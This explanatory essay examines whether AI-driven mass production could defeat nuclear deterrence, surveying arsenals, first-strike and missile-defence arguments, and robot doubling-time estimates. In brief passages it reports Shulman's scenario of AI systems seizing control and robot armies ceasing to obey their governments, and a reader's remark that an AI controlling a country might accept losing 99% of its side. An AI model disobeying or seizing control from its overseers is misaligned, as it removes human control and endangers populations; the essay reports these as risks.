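# Could AI-Driven Mass Production Overwhelm Nuclear Arsenals?

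## Nuclear deterrence and the idea of an industrial explosion

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a rival from some act, above all a nuclear attack, by making it expect nuclear retaliation. Since the late 1950s it has limited what the great powers will do to each other. Some writers on advanced AI now doubt that this limit will hold. They argue that automated factories able to build more automated factories could produce so many sensors, interceptors, strike drones and shelters that the state owning them would no longer need to fear a rival's warheads. Their argument combines Cold War strategy with a much newer conjecture about economic growth.

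### First strike, second strike

A first strike is a nuclear attack that comes before the other side has fired. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches careers and global risks, that striking first is suicidal so long as both states can answer an attack with unacceptable damage. Strategists call this condition mutual vulnerability, better known as mutual assured destruction. The arsenals can be unequal, provided enough of each would get through. There is no fixed number for "enough", which leaders have to judge under great fear.

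Winter-Levy illustrates the effect on power politics with the United States and Russia. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and its conventional forces are far stronger, yet Washington cannot push Moscow very far on anything Russia's leaders regard as vital, because they can always raise the risk of nuclear war. He takes from the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis the view that contests between nuclear states depend mostly on which side will run more risk, and less on material strength. If one side lost its second-strike capability, material strength would matter again, and a state with a runaway industrial lead would have a great deal of it.

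For retaliation to work, the weapons must survive, the order to fire must reach them, the warheads must get past any defences, and they must do terrible harm where they land. A state hoping to escape retaliation therefore has three main options:

- It can destroy the weapons first. Strategists call this counterforce, an attack on the opponent's nuclear forces as opposed to its cities and industry.
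- It can intercept the missiles in flight.
- It can survive the warheads that arrive, through shelters, evacuation and the dispersal of industry. This is civil defence.

Damage limitation means reducing the harm in any of these ways. Lalwani adds another possibility, disabling the networks that carry the launch order, but this mainly requires hackers and a few precise weapons, so it has little to do with mass production.

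The options reinforce one another. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) observes that the stronger a state's missile defence, the less thorough its first strike has to be. If, to use invented percentages, a strike destroyed 95% of a force of 1,800 warheads and interceptors stopped 90% of the remaining 90, nine would still get through. Both results would be astonishing by the standards of military engineering, yet the surviving warheads could destroy nine cities.

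### What is hard to find and what is hard to destroy

Nuclear states protect their weapons by hiding or armouring them, and most large arsenals use both methods.

A silo is a hardened underground tube that holds one missile. Anyone with satellite pictures can find a silo, but Pimpale estimates that destroying it takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. Silo missiles also react faster than any other part of a nuclear force, so they suit launch on warning, which means firing the retaliatory strike after sensors detect an attack and before it lands. The United States and Russia can both do this, and China seems to be acquiring the ability. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, cites a Pentagon assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90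 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. An attacker who targets silos therefore risks hitting them after their missiles have launched.

Mobile launchers are heavy trucks that carry and fire ballistic missiles. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not, which Winter-Levy attributes to how voters would feel about nuclear missiles on their highways. The trucks keep moving and hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels. They have little armour, so a weapon that arrives before a truck has moved will probably destroy it. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least five of Russia's road-mobile divisions now have a laser called Peresvet, which may be intended to help hide the trucks by blinding spy satellites.

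Ballistic missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar and almost every other electromagnetic signal, so searchers have to listen for boats built to be as quiet as possible, across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect, even from other submarines, that they sometimes collide. A submarine is vulnerable once located, and in port it is a large, unhardened target at a known location.

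Similarly, bombers sit at known airfields and survive an attack only if they take off in time. The Heritage Foundation notes in *America's Strategic Deterrent* that American bombers stood on daily alert during the Cold War, and warns that if an enemy did not have to worry about land-based missiles, it could destroy bombers and docked submarines with relatively few weapons. Heritage is a conservative think tank arguing for new land-based missiles, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it is right that aircraft on the ground are vulnerable. Ukrainian drones attacked Russian bomber airfields in June 2025, and Kristensen and Korda cite reported losses that year as one reason nobody outside Russia is sure how many of its bombers still work.

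If a state relies on this mixture, an attacker has to solve two different problems within the same few minutes. More sensors help the attacker find trucks and submarines but do almost nothing against concrete silos. More accurate or more powerful weapons help destroy the silos, but they can't hit a submarine that nobody has found.

### Arsenals in 2026

The standard public estimates of nuclear arsenals come from SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda lead the work for both, so agreement between their figures is not an independent check.

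Kristensen and Korda use three categories that popular accounts often mix up. The total inventory includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The military stockpile consists of warheads the armed forces could use, including those in storage. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The table gives their estimates for January 2026.

| | Total inventory | Military stockpile | Deployed | Deployed on land-based missiles | Deployed on submarines | Deployed at air bases |
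|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,042 | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 | about 970 | about 300, plus about 100 in Europe |
| Russia | 5,420 | 4,400 | 1,796 | about 892 | about 704 | about 200 |
| China | 620 | 620 | about 34 | no reliable split | no reliable split | no reliable split |

These numbers are uncertain. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda think it is closer to 4,400. Their figure for Chinese deployment rests partly on private remarks by American officials.

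The submarine column includes warheads loaded on boats in port, so the number at sea is smaller. Governments keep the daily patrol count secret, but Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 40 of Britain's 120 operationally available warheads are on the single submarine at sea at any time. For the larger navies, it is more useful to work out what one boat carries. An American submarine has 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, or 80 to 100 in total. Dividing Russia's 704 submarine warheads among the 11 or so boats not in long refit gives about 64 per boat. A Chinese boat has 12 missiles, and Kristensen and Korda assume one warhead on each. Winter-Levy speaks of as many as 200 warheads on one submarine, which is well above what any of the three navies now seems to load. His conclusion still holds, because a single American boat on patrol carries more warheads than the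 60 or so that Kristensen and Korda estimate North Korea has.

An attacker trying to disarm the United States would have to destroy 400 silo-based missiles, 14 submarines and 65 nuclear-capable bombers. Russia has 324 intercontinental missiles, some in silos and some on trucks, as well as 13 submarines and about 60 bombers. China has few warheads but about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, more than either rival, and about 130 of them are road-mobile. It also has six submarines and some 300 launchers for the shorter-range DF-26, about a third of them with a nuclear role. The Pentagon assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, so many of the roughly 320 silos there may be empty. An attacker would probably have to treat all of them as full.

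Nuclear arsenals vary in readiness as much as in size. Roughly 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes, whereas China still stores most of its warheads away from its missiles. China would therefore be much less prepared for a surprise attack, though its forces are changing quickly. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2025; since updated by FAS with 2026 figures) cites a Pentagon forecast that China will have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

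The United States and Russia could also deploy more warheads without building any. New START, the last treaty limiting their deployed warheads, expired in February 2026. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes about 1,930 American warheads in storage as a "hedge" against surprises. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Russia could raise its deployed force by up to 60% from its own reserve, though this would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines, and perhaps several years for all of its land-based missiles. So a state that feared a rival's growing defences could respond quickly by deploying stored warheads, before its factories produced anything new.

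### Why defence looked hopeless in the 1960s

American planners studied interception and shelter seriously in the 1960s. By 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded that defending American cities against a full Soviet attack was not worthwhile, although he approved a thin defence with China in mind. His reasoning was economic. A city defence has to stop nearly every warhead, while the attacker needs only a few to get through and can respond to each new interceptor with more missiles, more warheads or cheap decoys. The cost-exchange ratio is the amount the defender must spend to cancel one unit of the attacker's spending. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first.

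Civil defence looked somewhat better on price, since a simple fallout shelter is cheap. But fallout shelters do little for people close to the explosion, where blast and fire kill, and shelters that could withstand blast cost far more. People also need enough warning to reach a shelter. The Soviet Union could aim additional warheads at whatever the shelters had saved. No shelter programme of the period could have protected the factories and power stations that survivors would need.

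The United States and the Soviet Union acted on this conclusion in 1972 by signing a treaty that limited each to a token missile defence. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and is now planning a much larger system, Golden Dome. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. Russia's leaders have long worried that American missile defence threatens their second strike, and Kristensen and colleagues list that fear among the apparent motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation.

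McNamara's case rested on relative prices, which can change. Pimpale believes that AI could make a disarming strike feasible for this reason. He argues that the obstacles to such a strike have held because overcoming them at scale cost too much, not because any law of physics stands in the way. That is probably too strong for submarines, which are hard to detect in large part because of the physics of seawater, but it is a fair reading of the 1960s debate over interceptors and shelters.

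### The industrial explosion

The industrial explosion is a rapid acceleration of physical output that would begin once AI-run machines could build more of the machines that do the work. The term comes from *The Industrial Explosion*, which Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call a rough research note. Ordinary factories need workers, and the supply of workers grows slowly. If robots could do all the physical labour, including making robots and the plants that produce them, a larger stock of robots would build the next batch faster, and output would compound. Davidson and Hadshar picture an array of factories that together make every part the array needs, so no individual robot would have to copy itself. Before this stage, they expect AI systems to direct human workers, and much later they expect the machines to become microscopic. They tentatively put the initial doubling time, the period in which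 the stock of robots and factories doubles, at around a year.

Davidson and Hadshar distinguish an industrial explosion from the rapid software progress of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems. They expect industrial growth to start later and run more slowly at first, because physical tasks are more varied than AI research and developers have less data on them. The feedback is also slower, since a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. Once a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to produce millions of them. A state could therefore be far ahead in software but have very little extra hardware, and its rivals could see its factories being built.

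Software could make weapons cheaper even without robots. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in the cost of developing and making military hardware by the mid-2030s. The forecast rests on automating the engineering, testing and paperwork that account for much of the price of aerospace products. This automation would lower the cost of each interceptor or satellite, while Davidson and Hadshar's mechanism would also multiply the factories that make them.

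## The argument and its versions, 2023 to 2026

Most of the people who first argued that mass production could defeat a nuclear deterrent studied AI rather than nuclear strategy. They made the case in podcasts, essays and forum discussions, often in a few sentences of a longer argument about something else.

### A "helpless" power, 2023

In June 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a two-part interview with Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman argued that AI research could speed itself up. He said that the computing power a dollar could buy had risen a millionfold while the workforce needed to achieve this had risen only 18-fold. If AI systems running on the chips did the research, each improvement in the chips would add more researchers than the next improvement required.

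In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman described how AI systems might seize control from humans. One possibility was that governments would build robot armies that later stopped obeying them. He argued that governments would take this risk because rival powers distrust each other. Industry, and with it military strength, would grow so fast that a major power left out of the expansion "would be helpless before another one that had undergone it". Once a state had a robot industry, it could build a robot army within months.

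His remark does not mention nuclear weapons. But a power with a working second strike is hardly helpless, so if he meant it literally, the expansion would have to defeat nuclear deterrence too. Shulman also thought that a state with a lead of a year or two could put off building dangerous robot armies. He expected the worst risks when rivals became evenly matched and neither felt able to wait.

An online commenter went further the same year, proposing a way to defeat deterrence with almost no new weapons. The commenter argued that countries can hold each other hostage because their people live in dense cities on the surface and because specialists are expensive to train and replace. Robots with basic industrial skills could build bunkers for a whole population, and the commenter cited Switzerland's shelters as proof that this is possible. Stored copies of AI systems would preserve skills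 that now die with the people who have them. Robot factories would also make interceptors cheaper. The commenter blamed their high cost for the failure of Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s.

The commenter thought that one or two doublings of the economy would be enough to overwhelm a nuclear arsenal, since enough automated factories would survive a bombardment to rebuild the rest. This conclusion seems much too hasty, because the American economy is already nearly four doublings larger than Russia's and the United States still can't ignore Russia's arsenal. So the commenter's case has to depend on robots doing things that large economies have so far chosen not to do, such as moving a whole population underground.

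Other participants objected that destroying things costs much less than building them, and that modern economies depend on networks that are vulnerable to shocks. One pointed out that nuclear states without advanced AI would have a strong reason to attack before their deterrent became worthless. The commenter replied that attacking would guarantee the loss of all their major cities, whereas a dominant rival might never attack them.

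### Thousands of interceptors per missile, 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the nuclear claim explicit in Situational Awareness (2024), a series of essays about the approach of superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human scientists). He wrote that the military advantage from superintelligence "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He argued that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip behind enemy lines to locate and sabotage nuclear forces. Missile defence would also improve, and after an industrial explosion, robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.

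Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He infers that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because AI systems would do decades of military research in that time. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat is evidence only about conventional war. He also cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 weapons. The remaining three did limited damage because they carried conventional explosives, whereas three nuclear warheads could have destroyed three cities.

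Aschenbrenner's argument depends more on invention than on quantity, although he mentions "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". He expects economic growth to reach tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, a two-year lead would make an economy only about 1.7 times the size it would otherwise have been. He says GDP would give the leader an overwhelming edge "within at most a decade", which is much longer than the lead he thinks would be decisive. If two years are enough, new technology has to supply nearly all the advantage.

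Shulman expects much faster growth. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (2024), he described an economy that might eventually double every few months, and gave the fullest early statement of the argument from quantity. If the stock of equipment grew by several orders of magnitude, there could be "thousands, tens of thousands of interceptors" for each opposing missile, and similar numbers of tiny drones searching for nuclear weapons in the rival's territory. Machines that need no human operator can be very small, and a country's population no longer limits how many it can use. For Russia's 324 intercontinental missiles alone, his range implies several hundred thousand to more than 3 million interceptors.

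Shulman concluded that a country one or two years behind might offer "no contest". He meant that the leading country could disarm its rival with few casualties on either side, not just that it would survive a nuclear war with less damage. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed that if a disarming attack killed few people, leaders would have fewer moral reasons to hold back.

Shulman then described how a state could win without attacking. Most of the sunlight reaching Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and no state owns the Moon or the asteroids. These resources are nearly worthless today because they cost too much to use, but they would limit the size of a fully automated economy. If the number of robots doubled 12 times in a year, it would grow 4,096-fold. A rival a year behind could find the leader's machines already occupying the asteroids, and Shulman thought the rival would be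 too weak to remove them. The resource gap could then last indefinitely, even after every state had the same technology. Tom Davidson has since developed the case that one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

Shulman presented all this as a danger. He thought each bloc would probably dislike being helpless more than it would like having power over the others, so a deal should be possible if they negotiate before a scramble begins. In his second interview with 80,000 Hours, he mentioned nuclear deterrence only briefly. He expected the threat to it to appear around when AI could automate its own improvement, which was one of his reasons for saving any pause in AI development until then.

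### Doubts about the first strike, and a cheaper way to attempt it

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay written after the American government announced Golden Dome, accepts that AI could produce enormous advances in weapons but doubts that they would quickly disarm a major power. It considers three strategies for the leading country. The first is a first strike on the rival's weapons or commanders, and the second is defence against whatever the rival launches. The third is to avoid a nuclear response by making a series of small demands, none of which seems worth a nuclear war, while using propaganda or AI-assisted persuasion to weaken the rival's will to resist.

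The essay considers each strategy unlikely to work on its own. A first strike would have to destroy every target almost simultaneously, and the defender could make this harder with cheap decoys and camouflage. Missile defences would be very expensive, take years to build, and do nothing about nuclear torpedoes or bombs smuggled across a border. Making small demands could fail because nobody can reliably predict which one a frightened leader will find intolerable. The essay finds a combination more plausible, with a first strike destroying most of the arsenal and defences stopping the rest.

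Its conclusions vary by country. The United States would "probably not" be able to undermine China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep rebuilding its forces for as long as Washington was unsure that a strike would succeed. Russia has a larger arsenal but little ability to compete in AI, so its rivals might outgrow it and wait for a political collapse like the Soviet Union's. Smaller nuclear states would be even easier to overpower. On this view, nuclear weapons only give a state time, which is useful only if the state can develop or deploy AI itself.

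Govind Pimpale is more optimistic that a first strike could succeed, and his argument requires neither superintelligence nor self-expanding factories. His *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026) describes a scenario set between 2032 and 2038, when AI systems can do most routine office work and programming but still depend on human engineers to run experiments. The attacker would rely on three technologies that engineers already understand: satellite surveillance, about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and more accurate missiles. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could assemble these in two to five years.

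Pimpale thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible. Russian and Chinese mobile launchers would mostly be in their garrisons and bombers at their airfields, so only a few submarines would be hard to find. His attack uses nuclear weapons, unlike Shulman's drone attack, which would kill almost no one. He argues that accurate, low-yield warheads could hold deaths to tens of thousands, and that this would make the attack easier for leaders to contemplate.

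The attacker could prepare in secret, but a spy might expose the plan, and secrecy would help only if the war took place. If the attacker built the system openly, the rival might give in without fighting, but the rival would also have time to develop countermeasures. Pimpale expects the attacker to stay ahead because its research would be faster. He calls success a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Pimpale's definition requires only that a state can disable every other nuclear arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage.

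In his shorter article, Pimpale says that AI "could invert the cost-exchange ratio" and imagines interceptors at $100,000 each against missiles that still cost $1 million. This assumes that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold from his starting figure. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

### Four versions of the argument

These writers disagree about what would make the leader strong enough, and their claims are easier to assess if we separate four versions.

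- **Sheer quantity.** Automated factories make huge numbers of things that engineers can already design, especially interceptors and bunkers. The online commenter of 2023 held roughly this view.
- **Quantity plus better technology.** AI research also produces new sensors, stealthy miniature drones and better interceptors. Aschenbrenner and Shulman both argue this way, with Aschenbrenner leaning more heavily on technology and Shulman on growth.
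- **Cheaper design and engineering.** AI lowers the price of satellites, missiles and interceptors even if people still do the physical work. This is Pimpale's version.
- **Outgrowing a rival.** The leader takes such a large share of the world's resources that the rival becomes unimportant, and nobody has to destroy its arsenal. Shulman makes this case, and the essay on the second strike applies it to Russia.

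The versions can fail for different reasons. Slow progress in robotics would seriously weaken the argument from sheer quantity but only slightly weaken Pimpale's. If submarines remained impossible to track, a leader relying on a first strike would need much better defences, while one that intended only to outgrow its rival could still do so.

### The premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument step by step. In its most complete form, it has five premises:

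1. **Fast growth.** The leading state's output of machines grows many times faster than industrial output does today.
2. **A sufficient lead.** One state gets this growth, or the AI behind it, far enough ahead of its rival and keeps the lead long enough to use it.
3. **Conversion.** The leader turns its extra output into the right weapons, sensors and shelters, and they work when it needs them.
4. **No adequate answer.** The rival cannot restore its second strike cheaply enough or soon enough, whether by building more warheads, hiding its forces better or attacking the leader's factories.
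5. **Tolerable leakage.** Leakage, the warheads that get past the leader's attack and its defences, does no more harm than the leader is willing to accept.

If all five premises hold, mutual vulnerability has ended because the leader no longer has to fear retaliation. Moderate doubts about each premise can add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. For example, five independent premises with a 70% chance each would all be true only about 17% of the time. The real premises are not independent, since faster growth would also make a given lead more valuable and leave the rival less time to respond, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. But the conclusion still doesn't follow from fast growth alone.

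The need to convert industry to making interceptors is easy to overlook. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles. Multiplying that stock by Shulman's factor of 4,096 would give about 180,000, or roughly 550 for each of Russia's intercontinental missiles. To reach the thousands per missile that he and Aschenbrenner describe, the leader would also have to move a much larger share of its industry into making interceptors, then put them where they could reach a missile in time.

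The fourth premise depends partly on speed. Even the Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome would take three years to build, an estimate the essay on the second strike calls generous. In that time a rival could add warheads, sabotage the system or, as one participant in the 2023 discussion feared, attack before the defences were ready. The argument works only if the leader builds faster than the rival can adapt and the rival does not panic.

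How much leakage is tolerable depends on what the leader values, so the same number of surviving warheads could deter one government but not another. In the discussion below the essay, one reader noted that AI systems can be dispersed and restored from backups, so an AI in control of a country might accept the loss of 99% of its own side if the remainder could rebuild. The author replied that a democratic government would want to be almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response, but worried that leaders might take more risks with civilians' lives once automation had made civilians unnecessary to their country's strength.

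The table shows what each version requires.

| | Fast growth | Sufficient lead | Conversion | No adequate answer | Tolerable leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheer quantity | Yes, probably over many doublings | Yes, in factories | Yes, mainly interceptors and shelters | Yes | Yes, with shelters reducing the harm |
| Quantity plus better technology | Yes, but less if inventions do more | Yes, in research and factories | Yes, including weapons that nobody has yet built | Yes | Yes |
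| Cheaper design and engineering | No, but unit costs must fall sharply | Yes, in AI for engineering | Yes, mainly satellites, missiles and interceptors | Yes | Yes, after a first strike |
| Outgrowing a rival | Yes, for long enough to claim new resources | Yes, in growth | Only to hold what it claims | Yes, the rival must neither catch up nor stop the expansion | Only if the rival fights |

Outgrowing a rival seems to need the fewest military achievements, but it leaves the rival's arsenal intact. Shulman thinks a weaker state could not dislodge the leader's machines because of the gap in industrial equipment. That gap would matter in a fight over an asteroid, but it would not by itself stop the weaker state from threatening to strike the leader's cities unless the expansion ended. The leader would then need to disarm the rival, intercept its missiles or convince itself that the threat was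 a bluff.

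## Robot doubling time: how fast automated production could grow

Most versions of the mass-production argument depend on industry growing very quickly, and doubling time measures that speed. Ten doublings multiply a stock about a thousandfold, which would take a state ten years if the stock doubled every year and thirty if it doubled every three years.

Doubling time depends on how much a stock of machines produces in a year, how much of that output the owner turns into more machines, and how fast machines wear out. Suppose machines worth $1 billion produce $600 million of goods a year beyond the materials they use up, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. If the owner reinvests everything, $100 million replaces worn-out machines and $500 million adds new ones, so the stock grows by 50% a year. The growth rate is *g = sy − d*, where *s* is the share of output reinvested, *y* the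 yearly output per dollar of machines and *d* the rate of wear. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by *g*, or about 1.4 years here, provided new machines start work immediately. If the owner reinvests only half, $100 million of the $300 million reinvested still goes to replacing worn-out machines, so growth falls to 20% a year and doubling takes about three and a half years.

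Real economies reinvest far less. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. He attributes this low reinvestment to a lack of workers to staff extra factories, a limit that capable robots would remove.

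### Three stages of growth

Davidson and Hadshar describe an industrial explosion in three stages, each faster than the one before. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. Workers might carry phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI system follow the job and give advice, while other systems reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as AI took over office jobs. These gains multiply to twelvefold, which they round to ten. In the forum version of their note, they say this could happen within a few years.

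Tenfold looks optimistic. The threefold gain for firms comes from the gap between top and average firms, but top firms probably employ better workers, so the estimate may count some gains twice. Binder uses a much smaller gap in the third part of his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In American data, a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. He attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could improve, such as management and software. New manual workers would also need machines, so doubling their number would not double output unless someone built the equipment first.

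For the next stage, in which robot factories copy themselves, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed in two ways. The first starts with American manufacturers, who in 2022 added value equal to about 48% of what their buildings and equipment were worth. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI systems could run the factories better and cut this time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. That reduction depends on the same sort of productivity gain that makes the tenfold estimate doubtful.

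Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average person's productivity, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. At $100,000 per robot, it would earn back its price in five months. But that price assumes the maker spreads the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, the maker would have to recover that cost in one year, and building factories in a hurry would raise the price further. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They trust this calculation less than the one based on factories.

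The paper's main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix gives "a few years" as likely. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Growth would speed up as makers learned to build robots more cheaply. If the cost of a robot halves, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar expect costs to halve after every one to five doublings of the robot stock, based on past cost declines in other industries. If the stock starts out doubling once a year and costs halve every three doublings, the figure for the economy as a whole, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three eighteen months, and another three nine months. The stock would be 512 times its original size in a little over five years. However, those industries mostly grew over decades, and costs may not fall as readily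 when researchers have only a few months between doublings.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines do the building. Small things can usually be made quickly because they take in materials faster relative to their size. Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate how fast machines could reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce that quickly, but they start from ready-made food and don't need to manufacture computer chips. Earth would have room for many doublings. If robots were as energy-efficient as people and used 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet, it could support about 100 trillion of them, roughly a billion times the number of humanoids built so far.

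Shulman's example of 12 doublings in a year implies a doubling time of one month. That speed applies to this last stage, which is much more speculative than factories built with existing technology.

### Counting every industry

Davidson and Hadshar's factory estimate covers only the manufacturers' own buildings and machines. It leaves out the capital in the mills, power stations and mines that supply factories with steel and electricity. Binder counts the whole chain in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, though for an economy growing at an ordinary pace.

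Binder divides the economy into 398 industries and adds two more, one making robots and one supplying computing power, to replace human workers. He then looks for the fastest rate at which all these industries could grow together if nobody consumed anything. Each industry must produce enough to cover the materials that all the industries use up, replacements for worn-out capital, and the new capital needed for growth. In matrix form this is *x = Ax + Dx + gKx*, where *x* lists each industry's output, *A* gives the materials needed per unit of output, *D* the replacements, *K* the capital and *g* the growth rate. A higher *g* requires more new capital, so the maximum is the rate at which output just covers all three uses.

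The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row keeps the complications from the rows above it.

| | Plants run as they do today | Plants run round the clock, with normal stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Building and delivery take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
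| People also consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder thinks an automated economy would operate somewhere between running round the clock and never stopping. It would then double in nine to 14 months if nobody consumed anything, or in 15 to 26 months under his assumptions about ordinary saving. The price of robots matters surprisingly little. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000, but if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy would still double in about 18 months with plants running round the clock, before allowing for the other complications.

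Binder's result is weaker support for Davidson and Hadshar than it seems, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their factory method, Davidson commented on Binder's drafts, and both estimates use data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. A better check is Binder's comparison of 18 rich countries, which uses less detailed tables. He found an average doubling time of 1.3 years after leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose data look unreliable. Germany was slowest, at 1.8 years. The comparison does not cover Russia or China. In the comments below *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder said he could not find reliable Chinese data but would expect somewhat faster growth there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

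He thinks redesigning production for robots could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months without new technology. An automated firm would not need offices, for example. It could also buy cheap machines that wear out quickly, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. Some old methods might become worth reviving. A steel mill from 1947 needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which would be a good trade if robot labour cost very little.

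These estimates all assume an economy already organised for growth, which no present economy is. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output, but about 17% in the fastest-growing economy Binder models. Construction would have to rise from about 5% to nearly 20%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how quickly the United States could make this change if robots could do every job from the start. Energy production could not double within the first two years even if all the extra output went into growth. He expects the first doubling to take about four years and the second about two more.

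Making weapons would also slow growth. An interceptor cannot build another factory, so Binder's model counts it as consumption, like a television. He estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. At that rate, a state already organised for growth could expand its economy about fivefold in four years, or 16-fold if it reinvested everything and doubled annually. It would get a much larger arsenal by building factories first and weapons later, but it would have few weapons in the meantime.

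### What robot makers produce now

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that output doubles about every three years on average across five kinds of robot.

| | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
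| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Output of humanoid robots is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière doubt that this growth means much. Companies started from a few hundred machines, and customers mostly buy them for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work. Robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, may be a better guide to how slowly demand for a specialised robot grows.

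The scarcest parts for humanoid robots are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Load-bearing joints, such as those in the thighs, use planetary reducers, and factories worldwide make about 3 million of these a year. A humanoid needs about six, so current output would be enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year if no other customer bought any reducers. That is about 30 times as many humanoids as companies make now. Hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus robot could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

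Reducer suppliers can expand because their products do not need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking. If demand surged hugely at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think makers could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Making 300 to 500 million drones a year would be ambitious but physically possible, since drones need fewer specialised parts and factories. Military drones and interceptors would have other scarce components.

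These forecasts are compatible with Binder's. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots building robots and assume that human engineers and workers run the factories, whereas Binder assumes that people are no longer needed. Denain and Rivière are therefore a better guide to the first few years, before there are enough capable robots to make much difference to construction. Binder's results are not wildly different from theirs, with the robot population growing from almost nothing to tens of millions within several years of automation.

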